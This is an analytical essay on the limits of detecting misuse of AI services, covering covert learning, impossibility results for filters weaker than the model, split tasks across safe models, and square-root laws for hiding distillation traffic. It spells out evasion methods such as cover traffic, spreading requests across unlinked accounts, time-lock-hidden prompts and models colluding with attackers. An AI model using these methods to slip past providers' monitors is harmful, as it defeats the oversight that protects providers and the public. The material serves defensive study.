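Watermarks and limits appeal to providers who doubt that their detectors catch enough adversaries. Some theorists go further and prove that, under stated conditions, no detector, however well built, can stop adversaries without also stopping honest customers. The conditions matter as much as the conclusions, because some describe AI services well and others hardly at all.

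### When both kinds of traffic look the same

Let *P* be the distribution of adversarial cases and *Q* the distribution of benign ones, where a case is everything the detector reads before it decides. The total variation distance δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of cases *A*:

δ = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector flags some set of cases. If that set is *A*, its detection rate *d* is *P*(*A*) and its false positive rate *f* is *Q*(*A*), so

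|*d* − *f*| = |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| ≤ δ.

A detector that decides partly by chance picks at random among such sets, so the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate is an average of gaps no larger than δ, and is therefore no larger than δ itself. If adversarial and benign cases have the same distribution, every detector's detection rate equals its false positive rate.

Suppose a detector sees only the subject of each request, with these invented shares:

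| Subject | Benign requests | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 55% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 20% |
| Everything else | 40% | 25% |

The largest gap comes from flagging both coding and mathematics, which catches 75 per cent of adversarial requests and 60 per cent of benign ones, so δ is 0.15. No provider could flag 60 per cent of its benign requests. If it can flag only 0.1 per cent of them, the bound allows a detection rate of up to 15.1 per cent, but the best strategy here is to flag one mathematics request in a hundred, which catches only 0.2 per cent of adversarial requests. At the low false positive rates that a large service needs, a detector may do much worse than the bound allows.

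The distance δ depends on what data the detector uses. In the earlier example of the mail server, defenders and attackers sent identical words, so δ was 0 for the text. When the provider also asked for proof of working in security, 90 per cent of defenders and 10 per cent of attackers could supply it, which raised δ to 0.8. Extra evidence can never lower δ, because a detector can ignore it. Payment records might therefore help separate the two groups even when the text provably cannot.

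*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) extends the argument to groups of accounts. Suppose that in a share *r* of weeks, some honest group of customers behaves exactly as a distillation campaign would. A detector that raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can then catch the campaign with probability at most α/*r*. If α is 1 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent. A detector that caught the campaign more often would also flag the honest group more than 5 per cent of the times it appeared, and so raise false alarms in more than 1 per cent of all weeks.

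Some honest groups of accounts trigger detectors about as often as colluding ones do. Khilar tested three detectors on 17 weeks of real chatbot conversations, adding 50 colluding accounts that sent prompts from a mathematics training set. The detectors caught the campaign in 86, 97 and 100 per cent of weeks. When ten accounts instead ran a standard mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might, they raised alarms in 87, 97 and 100 per cent of weeks. The detectors were responding to coordinated changes of subject, which both activities produce.

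Detectors that remember earlier requests face a similar trade-off. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors and relate the bounds to the false positive rate.

### Queries that look random to any efficient observer

Few adversaries can match honest traffic exactly, but cryptography shows how they could escape detection without doing so. The two distributions can be far apart as long as no efficient program can distinguish them. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, suppose a million-bit file is encrypted with a 128-bit key. Encrypting a given text can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible files, so the distance from random data is almost 1. But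 an observer without the key would have to try an impossible number of keys to detect the difference.

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) applies this idea to learning. In its example, a drug company pays an outside laboratory to test molecules. The company wants to learn which structures have an effect, but the laboratory, which sees every test and result, should learn nothing it could sell to a competitor. A covert learning algorithm guarantees that the company ends up with a model close to the best of the type it chose. It also guarantees that an efficient program could forge a record of tests and results that no efficient observer could distinguish from the real one, even though the program has only random examples and doesn't know what type of model the company is after.

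The second guarantee is that the record reveals no more than random examples would, so it is useful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of bits. Each example is a random string labeled with whether the secret positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. A computer could find the secret positions by solving linear equations if every label were correct, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors.

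Under versions of this assumption, Canetti and Karchmer construct covert learning algorithms for noisy parity functions and for decision trees of moderate size, which classify an input through a series of simple tests. The learner uses private random choices to form its queries and interpret the answers. An observer without those choices sees only queries that look random. Canetti and Karchmer point out that this could defeat monitors such as PRADA.

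An observational defence tries to detect copying of a model from the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if it lets benign clients use the model freely, and sound if it stops adversarial clients from copying it. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer proved that for models equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient observational defence can be sound if it meets a basic standard of completeness. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe.

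No efficient test can reliably distinguish a covert learner's queries from random ones. A defence is itself an efficient test, so if it lets through clients whose queries are random, it must let the covert learner through almost as often. A defence that reliably told these clients apart from the covert learner could be used to solve the noisy parity problem.

The theorem's setting is very different from a chatbot's, however. It assumes that honest clients send queries that look random, but random strings would stand out among requests for help with essays and code. Karchmer extended the method to other distributions in which each part of the input varies independently, but only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs. The words of a sentence do not vary independently, and a large language model is much more complex than a small decision tree. The number of queries that the theorem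 counts as efficient could also be more than a distiller can afford. Still, the theorem refutes the hope that a better statistical test on queries could protect every kind of model.

Sharing evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) study learners who divide their queries among several servers and want to keep the function they are learning secret, even if all but one of the servers pool their records. They found an efficient method for a broad class of mathematical functions. A model sold through several cloud platforms is in a comparable position if one platform doesn't share its records, although nobody has shown that the method works on language models.

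### Filters weaker than the model

Covert learning concerns copying, while the best-known limit for harmful requests comes from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025). They ask whether a provider can always build a filter that uses less computation than the model, passes honest prompts and stops every prompt that would lead to a harmful answer. The question only makes sense if the filter uses less computation, since a provider with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter as its model.

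Ball and colleagues' main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of honest prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the honest ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computing to open, even with many machines in parallel. A filter with too little computing time cannot detect a locked message, while a model with more time can open it and act on it.

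They also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker, and one for filters that read answers.

| What the filter reads | What the model does | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spends enough computing time to open the puzzle | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any that run significantly faster than the model |
| Prompt | Shares a secret key with the attacker | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Any efficient filter |
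| Prompt | Publishes one key and keeps the matching secret key | Public-key encryption exists | Any efficient filter |
| Prompt and answer | Gives answers that look safe but have harmful consequences | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model |

Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions, so the weak point of the argument is the model. The theorem states that *some* model defeats the filters, and Ball and colleagues built one for the purpose. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that artificial flaws tend to become real ones. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network by using a weakness that had seemed a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem and concludes that the result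 should hold for any filter-based system. It also reports that researchers inspired by the theorem got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial models, so the gap in computing power matters outside the proof.

The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's production system uses far less compute than Claude, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its probe reads the model's activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that lack this access, which comes close to an argument for probes. But no theorem guarantees that probes will succeed, and Google's probes missed many rewritten attacks.

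The result for answers is even narrower in scope because it assumes a judge of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that if anyone could compute that judgement, it would itself be a filter. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses this to build a working defence. A provider that can judge every answer, and has one answer it knows to be safe, can substitute that answer for any it judges harmful. This blocks every answer that is harmful by the judge's standard and leaves acceptable answers unchanged.

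An expert can often recognise instructions for a chemical weapon, so this defence is realistic in that case. It is less realistic for Ball and colleagues' example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. It doesn't help against distillation, because no single answer is harmful.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* also explains why finding failures by testing is easier than certifying safety. Anyone can show that every defence on a list fails by producing one successful attack on each. Showing that a defence works requires showing that no possible prompt defeats it. Deciding whether the list contains a safe defence is co-NP-complete, so computer scientists expect that a positive answer has no short, easily checked proof in general.

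A provider might instead have its filter rewrite every prompt to destroy any instructions an attacker has hidden. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too if watermarks exist that survive the filter's changes, because a hidden instruction could survive in the same way. Existing watermarks often do not survive rephrasing, so a filter that rewrites prompts may still work.

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, made a much stronger claim, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. It assumes only that AI systems work by computation. But the unprovable statement it relies on is about the length of the shortest program that can print a given prompt. A filter can block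 a prompt without proving anything about that length, and a filter that blocks all prompts lets no harmful one through. The long record of jailbreaks is better evidence for NIST's claim than this proof is.

### Safe answers that combine into a harmful result

The limits on filters concern harm that is present but hidden. In a split task, the harm may be absent from every answer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write a forbidden result *w* as

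*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where the *e*'s are pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. A filter that judges each answer separately can confirm that every piece is permissible, but this does not make *w* permissible. A person's street, working hours and holiday dates are harmless facts one at a time, and together they tell a burglar when a house will be empty.

To rule out such combinations, a provider would have to forbid pieces until the remaining ones could not form anything harmful. Any text breaks down into words and finally letters, so a complete guarantee would leave the model almost useless. Glukhov and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for filters that check only answers. If the filter allows even two different answers and the model follows instructions perfectly, a user could in principle extract forbidden content piece by piece.

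Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean little in practice, because the user has to know *S* already. Someone who could assemble a forbidden text from single letters must already know the text, so they learn nothing from the model. The danger depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the pieces and how much in knowing how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues think providers can assess this only case by case.

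Their other results have similar gaps. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, so no filter can recognise all malicious code. Strictly, this applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, though antivirus companies face a similar problem in practice. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter can't judge an answer if the user may have a private way of decoding it. They note that their strict result doesn't apply to filters that read the prompt as well as the answer, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier. They did not consider filters that read a model's internal activity.

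The pieces may also come from different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an adversary who can use both a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The adversary gives the capable model the difficult but harmless part of a task and the weaker model the easy but harmful part. In their experiments, such combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious answer.

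Even a perfect content classifier at the capable model's provider would have nothing to flag in such a case. The provider's records might be identical to those of honest work, in which case the first limit applies with a distance of 0. Testing the model before release wouldn't reveal the problem either, unless the testers also had the weaker model.

The argument is weakest when the harmful part of the task is itself difficult, because the weaker model then can't do it. The argument also assumes that nobody sees the pieces together. Within one service, a monitor with memory can connect some of them, as Brown and colleagues showed in experiments on split tasks. Antitrust and privacy rules limit what companies share with each other, but these limits are legal rather than mathematical and could change.

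### Impossible in general or too costly for most

These theorems address whether an adversary could escape detection, but not how much escaping would cost. A provider may be content if it costs more than the result is worth. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe saving money as a primary incentive for copying a model, since training one from scratch is expensive. A defence that removes most of the saving can deter a copier even if copying remains possible.

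Suppose the total variation distance between a distiller's prompts and honest traffic is 0.8. If the distiller makes only one request in 20 useful and the other 19 match honest traffic perfectly, the distance for each request falls to 0.8/20, or 0.04. But the distiller now pays for 20 answers to get one useful one, so at 50 cents an answer, each useful answer costs $10. The remaining difference also adds up when a detector pools many requests.

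Khilar measured how much training benefit a distiller loses by avoiding detection. A small student model that initially solved 3.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 openly repetitive queries. A campaign of real users' prompts with a larger share of mathematics, which theory predicts to be the hardest to detect, gained 2.2 points. The most effective campaign that evaded every detector gained 4.4 points, or 42 per cent of the gain from the repetitive queries. The hidden campaigns lacked prompts that were both useful for training and typical of real users.

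These are small experiments, with one student model, 400 test problems and two runs. The colluding accounts also made up at least 14 per cent of those monitored, and Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5 per cent or less. Another student, which already had the mathematical skill and only needed to learn the answer format, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts, and disguised prompts worked as well as obvious ones. Disguise was a serious handicap only when the student had a lot to learn. A laboratory that wants to polish an ability its model already has may therefore lose very little by hiding.

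In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, Vassilev recommends constant testing, frequent updates and plans for recovering from attacks, so that finding a new weakness costs more than attackers can spend. This advice doesn't depend on the incompleteness proof. The approach works better against fraudsters and people rushing to distill a model than against a government or someone who needs only one answer about a weapon.

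Relays are the practical case closest to the theory. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, it spread them over 5,380 accounts, which Khilar calculates is about six requests per account per day. Because the requests came from customers, Moonshot did not have to imitate ordinary use. If a relaying account's requests have the same distribution as those of ordinary customers, no monitor that reads only requests can separate them. Khilar did not test whether the distributions match. An account that mixes several people's conversations, or forwards only the most valuable ones, could still look different. Anthropic did identify Moonshot's relay, so it had some evidence that distinguished the relay from ordinary use.

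Khilar proposes an active test, in which the provider slows a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether the group's work moves to other accounts. Because the periods are random, an adversary cannot arrange in advance for the test to look normal. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work this way, but it also raised an alarm in 82 to 98 per cent of runs for an honest team whose software switched to backup accounts when the service slowed. The test took three months to complete.

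## How much traffic a detector needs before it can tell

An active test like Khilar's takes months, and a passive detector also has to wait until it has collected enough traffic. A small campaign can differ clearly from honest use and still involve too few requests to rule out chance. Whether pattern detection works therefore depends on how many requests an adversary has to send, which its supporters and critics disagree about.

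### How much chance can hide

Suppose half of honest requests and all adversarial requests concern coding. Among a million honest requests, the expected number about coding is 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. If 1,400 of the million are adversarial, the expected number rises by only 700, because half of the honest requests they replace would have concerned coding anyway. Honest traffic alone produces a surplus of 700 or more, which is 1.4 standard deviations, about 8 per cent of the time.

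In 100 million requests, the usual fluctuation is 5,000, only ten times as large as in one million, because random deviations partly cancel out. If the adversarial share stays at 0.14 per cent, it adds 70,000 coding requests, or 14 times the fluctuation, which is easy to detect. To stay as inconspicuous as before, the adversary can send only 14,000 requests, ten times as many in 100 times the traffic.

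The same reasoning works for any mix of requests. Let *Q*(*y*) be the share of honest requests that are of kind *y*, and *P*(*y*) the share of adversarial ones. The chi-squared distance between the two is

χ² = Σ (*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*))² / *Q*(*y*).

It is 0 if the two mixes are identical. In the coding example it is 0.5²/0.5 + 0.5²/0.5 = 1.

Now let the provider give each request of kind *y* the score *P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*) − 1, which is high for kinds that are commoner in adversarial traffic. Honest requests score 0 on average, with a variance of χ², and adversarial requests score χ² on average. Over *n* requests the total fluctuates by about √(*n*χ²), and a share *r* of adversarial requests raises it by *nr*χ². The increase, measured in units of the fluctuation, is

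*z* = *nr*χ² / √(*n*χ²) = *r*√(*n*χ²).

When the adversarial share of traffic, *r*, is small, the evidence available to the best test is *nr*²χ², where *n* is the number of requests and χ² measures how much adversarial requests differ from benign ones. Doubling the traffic doubles the evidence, while doubling the adversarial share quadruples it.

These formulas apply known results about secret messages to API requests. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that a sender hiding from a listening "warden" on a noisy radio channel can transmit a number of bits that grows only with the square root of the number of times the channel is used. If the sender tries to transmit more, either the warden is likely to detect the transmission or the recipient can't read it reliably. Steganography, the practice of hiding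 messages in pictures and other files, has a similar law. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a file with four times as many elements can hold a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, worked out the exact constant for a broad class of channels. They measure detectability by relative entropy, which in this case is about half the evidence, or *nr*²χ²/2. If an adversary keeps that quantity at 1 or below, it can send up to

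*rn* = √(2*n*/χ²)

requests, which is 1,414 in a million at a distance of 1.

The best test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would still catch an adversary at this limit about 41 per cent of the time. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the best test would catch it about 5 per cent of the time. If the adversary sent 4,500 requests in the million instead, even the stricter test would catch it 92 per cent of the time.

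The calculation assumes that the provider knows both mixes exactly. A real provider doesn't know what the next distiller will send, so it needs more traffic than the calculation suggests. Honest requests also arrive in conversations, which makes the random fluctuations larger. If all honest requests came in conversations of ten requests on a single subject, about three times as many adversarial requests could go undetected among those fluctuations.

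The square-root law doesn't hold in every model of hidden communication, and in some the hidden message can grow in proportion to the cover (*Reliable Deniable Communication*, 2013). Wang and his co-authors identify one such case, in which the sender can combine signals so that they look exactly like the background noise. Likewise, if an adversary's useful requests exactly match honest traffic, the distance between the two is 0 and there is no limit on how many the adversary can send undetected.

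### Giveaway requests and unlinked accounts

The limit falls quickly when an adversary needs requests that honest customers seldom send. If all its requests are of a kind that makes up 1 per cent of honest traffic, the distance is 99, and only about 140 of them can hide in a million requests. If honest customers never send that kind, the formula divides by zero and a single request exposes the adversary. Wang and colleagues therefore rule out any signal that background noise could never produce. The case for judging weapons requests by their content rests on the same fact, since a classifier doesn't need a pattern if one request is enough.

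Unlinked accounts help the adversary. In a campaign of 100,000 requests, a tenth of them adversarial, at a distance of 1, the evidence depends on which requests the provider examines together.

| Requests examined together | Evidence (*nr*²χ²) |
|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 1,000 |
| One account, if the campaign uses 1,000 | 1 |
| One account, if the campaign uses 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 million requests from the whole service, including the campaign | 1 |

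If an attacker splits a fixed amount of traffic evenly across *K* accounts, each account contains 1/*K* of the evidence. With 1,000 accounts, about one honest account in six deviates from normal more than the attacker's typical account does. Pooling traffic from the whole service doesn't help either, because only one request in 10,000 in the pool is adversarial.

Linking the campaign's accounts restores the evidence, and the provider doesn't have to link them perfectly. If it mistakenly groups them with nine times as much honest traffic, the evidence falls from 1,000 to 100, which is still ten times the usual fluctuation. Even a rough clue, such as a shared payment processor or a similar sign-up date, can therefore be enough to reveal a campaign. Researchers in steganography study the same two problems. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes a hider who spreads a message over many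 pictures, and investigators who pool weak evidence from all the pictures one person holds.

A provider that can't link the accounts can still check whether more accounts than usual look slightly odd. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* analyses when this test can succeed. If the adversarial accounts number fewer than the square root of all accounts, such as fewer than 1,000 in a million, each of them has to stand out, and more so the rarer they are. Even then, the provider would learn from a positive result only that some accounts are adversarial, not which ones.

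### Drift sets a floor

As the provider collects more traffic, chance fluctuations shrink as a share of the total, but changes in what honest customers do may not. A new coding tool or the start of the university term can alter the mix of requests for weeks. Suppose the share of honest requests that are about coding shifts unpredictably by half a percentage point. In the earlier example, each adversarial request adds only half a coding request to the expected total, so a shift of that size could hide an adversarial share of 1 per cent.

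| Requests observed | Adversarial requests that chance can hide | Adversarial requests that drift can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 141 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,414 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 14,142 | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 141,421 | 100 million |

Beyond about 20,000 requests, drift can hide more adversarial use than chance can, and collecting more data no longer lowers the share that can go unnoticed. At an assumed 100 million requests a day, Alibaba's spring campaign would have made up 0.64 per cent of the traffic. Chance could have hidden about 95,000 of the campaign's 28.8 million exchanges, but drift of half a percentage point could have hidden all of them from a provider that looked only at the service's overall mix of subjects.

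Radio engineers call this kind of limit the "SNR wall", after the signal-to-noise ratio. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) explains that when the noise level is uncertain, a receiver can't reliably detect a signal below a certain strength, however long it monitors the channel.

Drift is unreliable cover, though, because the adversary can't predict it either. In *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, He, Yan and colleagues (2016) criticised earlier work for assuming that the noise was always at its worst for the warden. If the noise in their model can lie anywhere between half and double its usual level, the earlier standard counts a signal of up to 1.5 times the usual noise as hidden. But the signal has to be about 20 times weaker to keep the warden's errors, averaged over all noise levels, at 90 per cent of those from blind guessing.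 In API traffic, an adversary's coding requests might arrive in a week when honest coding work also rises, and together they could exceed anything the provider has seen before.

The provider can also lower the floor by comparing one group of accounts with the rest of the service. This removes most of the effect of changes that occur everywhere, such as a new tool that increases coding requests. The provider can also keep updating its baseline for normal use, as Liu and colleagues recommend for their detector of unusual traffic windows. But if it updates too readily, it may come to treat a slow campaign as normal, and Liu's team found that contaminated records sharply reduced detection.

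### Why a reseller's customers are free cover

An adversary that needs to make *a* useful requests can stay within the square-root limit by adding cover traffic until the total reaches *a*²χ²/2. This total grows with the square of the number of useful requests. At a distance of χ = 1, hiding 1,000 useful requests takes 500,000 requests in total, which would cost $5,000 at a cent per request. Hiding 10,000 takes 50 million, which would cost $500,000.

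Any customer's requests are partly hidden among those of the service's other customers, but an adversary loses this protection once the provider links its accounts. The provider then only has to examine the traffic in those accounts. An ordinary distiller has to pay for all of that traffic, while a reseller's customers pay for their own requests. Even if a provider had linked every account in the proxy network from Anthropic's February 2026 report, it would still have had to find the laboratories' requests among those of unrelated customers.

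These customers also make the background traffic harder to predict. A provider may know its usual mix of requests but has little basis for predicting what a particular reseller's customers will ask in a given week. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes a close parallel in radio. The jammer doesn't coordinate with the sender, but its interference leaves the warden unsure what background to expect, which lets the sender exceed the square-root limit. Students and programmers who buy cheap access can have the same effect without knowing that a laboratory shares their accounts.

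A reseller's mixed traffic hides the distiller better than it hides the reseller, because thousands of unrelated people using one set of accounts is itself unusual. A provider that forbids resale can ban the accounts without working out which requests came from the distiller.

### How many requests each adversary needs

A jailbreak may need to succeed only once, and a split task might take a few dozen requests. The number of requests needed for distillation varies much more, because teaching a model new knowledge takes far more examples than getting it to use what it already knows.

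In several experiments in 2025, very few examples were enough to bring out long, step-by-step reasoning. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, trained a student model with 32 billion parameters on 20 worked solutions from a reasoning model. On 256 competition mathematics problems, its average accuracy was 17.1 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for a specialised mathematics model more than twice its size. With 50 solutions it reached 19.3 per cent. But the same material did not work on student models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

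The source of the examples also mattered. Du's team asked former mathematics competitors to write detailed solutions to the same 50 problems and revise them several times. Student models trained on these solutions scored between 3.9 and 5.5 per cent. Those trained on thousands of solutions from a model without long reasoning at best matched the larger mathematics model. A few answers from the right model can therefore improve a student more than many from elsewhere, which makes it harder for a provider to detect distillers by their volume.

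Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained their student on 817 carefully chosen examples. It solved 57.1 per cent of problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, while an earlier model trained on about 100 times as much data solved 6.5 per cent. They argue that 817 examples were enough because the student had already learned the mathematics in its original training and only needed to be shown how to use it. If so, the result wouldn't carry over to a subject the student doesn't know. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) used 17,000 examples, 12,000 in mathematics and 5,000 in coding.

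However, producing a training set can take many more requests than the set has examples. Du and his co-authors generated 512 solutions to each of 50 problems, or 25,600 in all, and kept one correct solution per problem. Ye's team selected its 817 problems from tens of millions, but it filtered them with openly available models, so a company like Anthropic would have had no record of that work.

A leading laboratory collects much more. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI puts the usual size of a fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. According to Lawfare, Google's reported case involved fewer, at 100,000 queries to Gemini. The table shows how much total traffic it would take to hide each quantity if the distance were 1 and there were no drift.

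| Aim | Useful requests | Total traffic needed to hide them |
|---|---|---|
| Split task | 30 | 450 |
| Competition mathematics, as in *LIMO* | 817 | 330,000 |
| Reasoning in mathematics and coding | 17,000 | 145 million |
| The Gemini case | 100,000 | 5 billion |
| A leading laboratory's fine-tuning set | 1 million | 500 billion |

A service with 100 million requests a day would take almost 14 years to receive 500 billion, but less than a second to receive 450. Even if only one honest request in 1,000 resembled the questions in a split task, about seven minutes of traffic could hide the task. The provider's best chance is to recognise that the 30 requests belong together, but even then an honest specialist might have sent the same ones.

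Jailbreaks don't fit the table because the number of failed attempts varies so much. An attacker who succeeds on the first try leaves no pattern, but one who tries hundreds of variants sends many similar requests, which a monitor that stores past requests can group. The detection limit therefore depends on how hard the model is to jailbreak, so stronger refusals also make detection easier by forcing attackers to make more attempts.

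### The dispute over Chinese models

There is a dispute about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models, and part of it is whether leading laboratories need a million answers or could manage with far fewer.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which they say extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. They also say distillation greatly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

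The White House made a more limited claim in an April memo. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He acknowledged that the models don't reproduce the originals' full abilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

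The volume of a campaign shows that a company wanted the data, but not how much the data improved its model. Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after the original R1, so they can't have contributed to it, though they may have helped with later versions of V3.

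*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a sceptical article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, and that the far larger volume from Moonshot and MiniMax was enough to improve their models meaningfully but still not crucial. Its main reason is that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where a laboratory can't replace the model's own attempts with Claude's answers.

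In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) describes distilled data as an optional "cold start" that gets a model to the point where reinforcement learning can take over. DeepSeek's R1 paper described a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. American laboratories buy worked solutions from human experts, and Chinese laboratories could do the same. Beren thinks they distil instead mainly because it is much cheaper. He works at Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, so he knows the practice first-hand but has an interest in defending it.

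The experiment by Du and colleagues counts against part of this argument, because solutions by human experts failed where a model's solutions worked. But it tested only 50 human solutions to each version of the task, and a laboratory could buy many more. The experiment also supports Beren, because the successful examples came from QwQ, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, so a laboratory that needs a cold start may not need Claude or GPT.

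The strongest model isn't always the best teacher either. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often taught students less well than one with 32 billion. Lambert reports similar difficulties in open projects. He thinks distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and that its overall contribution is shrinking. He also thinks the timing makes it unlikely that distilling Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3. That is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data, though the agencies may have intelligence that he can't see.

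The two sides agree more than they appear to. Distillation can save a company a great deal of time and money without being essential. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that ending it would temporarily set back some laboratories, and would hurt small independent ones more than large technology companies. Such a setback would be consistent with the agencies' claims about cost and speed, but not with their description of distillation as the core of the companies' work.

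The sceptics' view is in one respect more worrying for a provider. A laboratory that depends on millions of answers, as the agencies believe, has to send enough traffic for a good detector to find, but one that needs only a few thousand to start reinforcement learning in a new field could get them without leaving a clear pattern. Lambert's figure of a million prompts suggests that laboratories collect far more than a few thousand today, but they may do so because the answers are cheap, and could manage with fewer if detection improved.

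### What would settle the middle cases

A laboratory that wants a million answers sends enough traffic to give the detector the advantage, provided the detector can link even some of the accounts. The adversary has the advantage when a task is split up or a jailbreak succeeds early, unless the text of a request reveals the misuse. Distilling a single skill takes between a thousand and a hundred thousand requests, and either side could have the advantage in that range.

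A provider could measure how much exchanges with its model help a distiller by distilling the model itself. It would train separate copies of a large open-weight model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million exchanges, then give those copies, and one that had received no distilled data, the same reinforcement learning. Comparing the copies would show how much each batch of exchanges improved the open-weight model after full training. The provider would have to count every request made, not only those whose answers were kept for training.

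The provider would then mix the same requests into its recorded traffic, spread over as many accounts as real campaigns use, and count how many it took to trigger its detector at an acceptable false positive rate. If the student made most of its improvement before that point, detection based on volume would be a poor defence for that skill. If the gains continued well beyond it, a distiller would have to choose between a weaker model and a high risk of being caught. Khilar's experiment did something similar with a small student and at most 3,000 queries, but without reinforcement learning or a provider's real traffic. Repeating the test in different months would also measure drift, which is not possible with any of the public test collections.

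## What false alarms cost and who bears them

A provider can't decide what false positive rate is acceptable without comparing the costs of its two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that a case is adversarial, given everything the provider knows about it. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the case through has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The provider should therefore act when

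*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The mail-server example used the same comparison to decide whether to answer a question for everybody. Here the comparison gives a threshold for a single case, and that threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

### A weapons request and a distillation request

Suppose someone asks a detailed question about how a virus behaves. If the sender is planning an attack, a good answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm *M* is $10 million. If the sender is an honest biologist, blocking the request wastes ten minutes of their time, worth $10. With these invented figures, the threshold for blocking is about a one-in-a-million chance that the sender is an attacker. At that threshold, the provider blocks 999,999 honest biologists for each attacker, and their combined loss about equals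 the $10 million of expected harm prevented.

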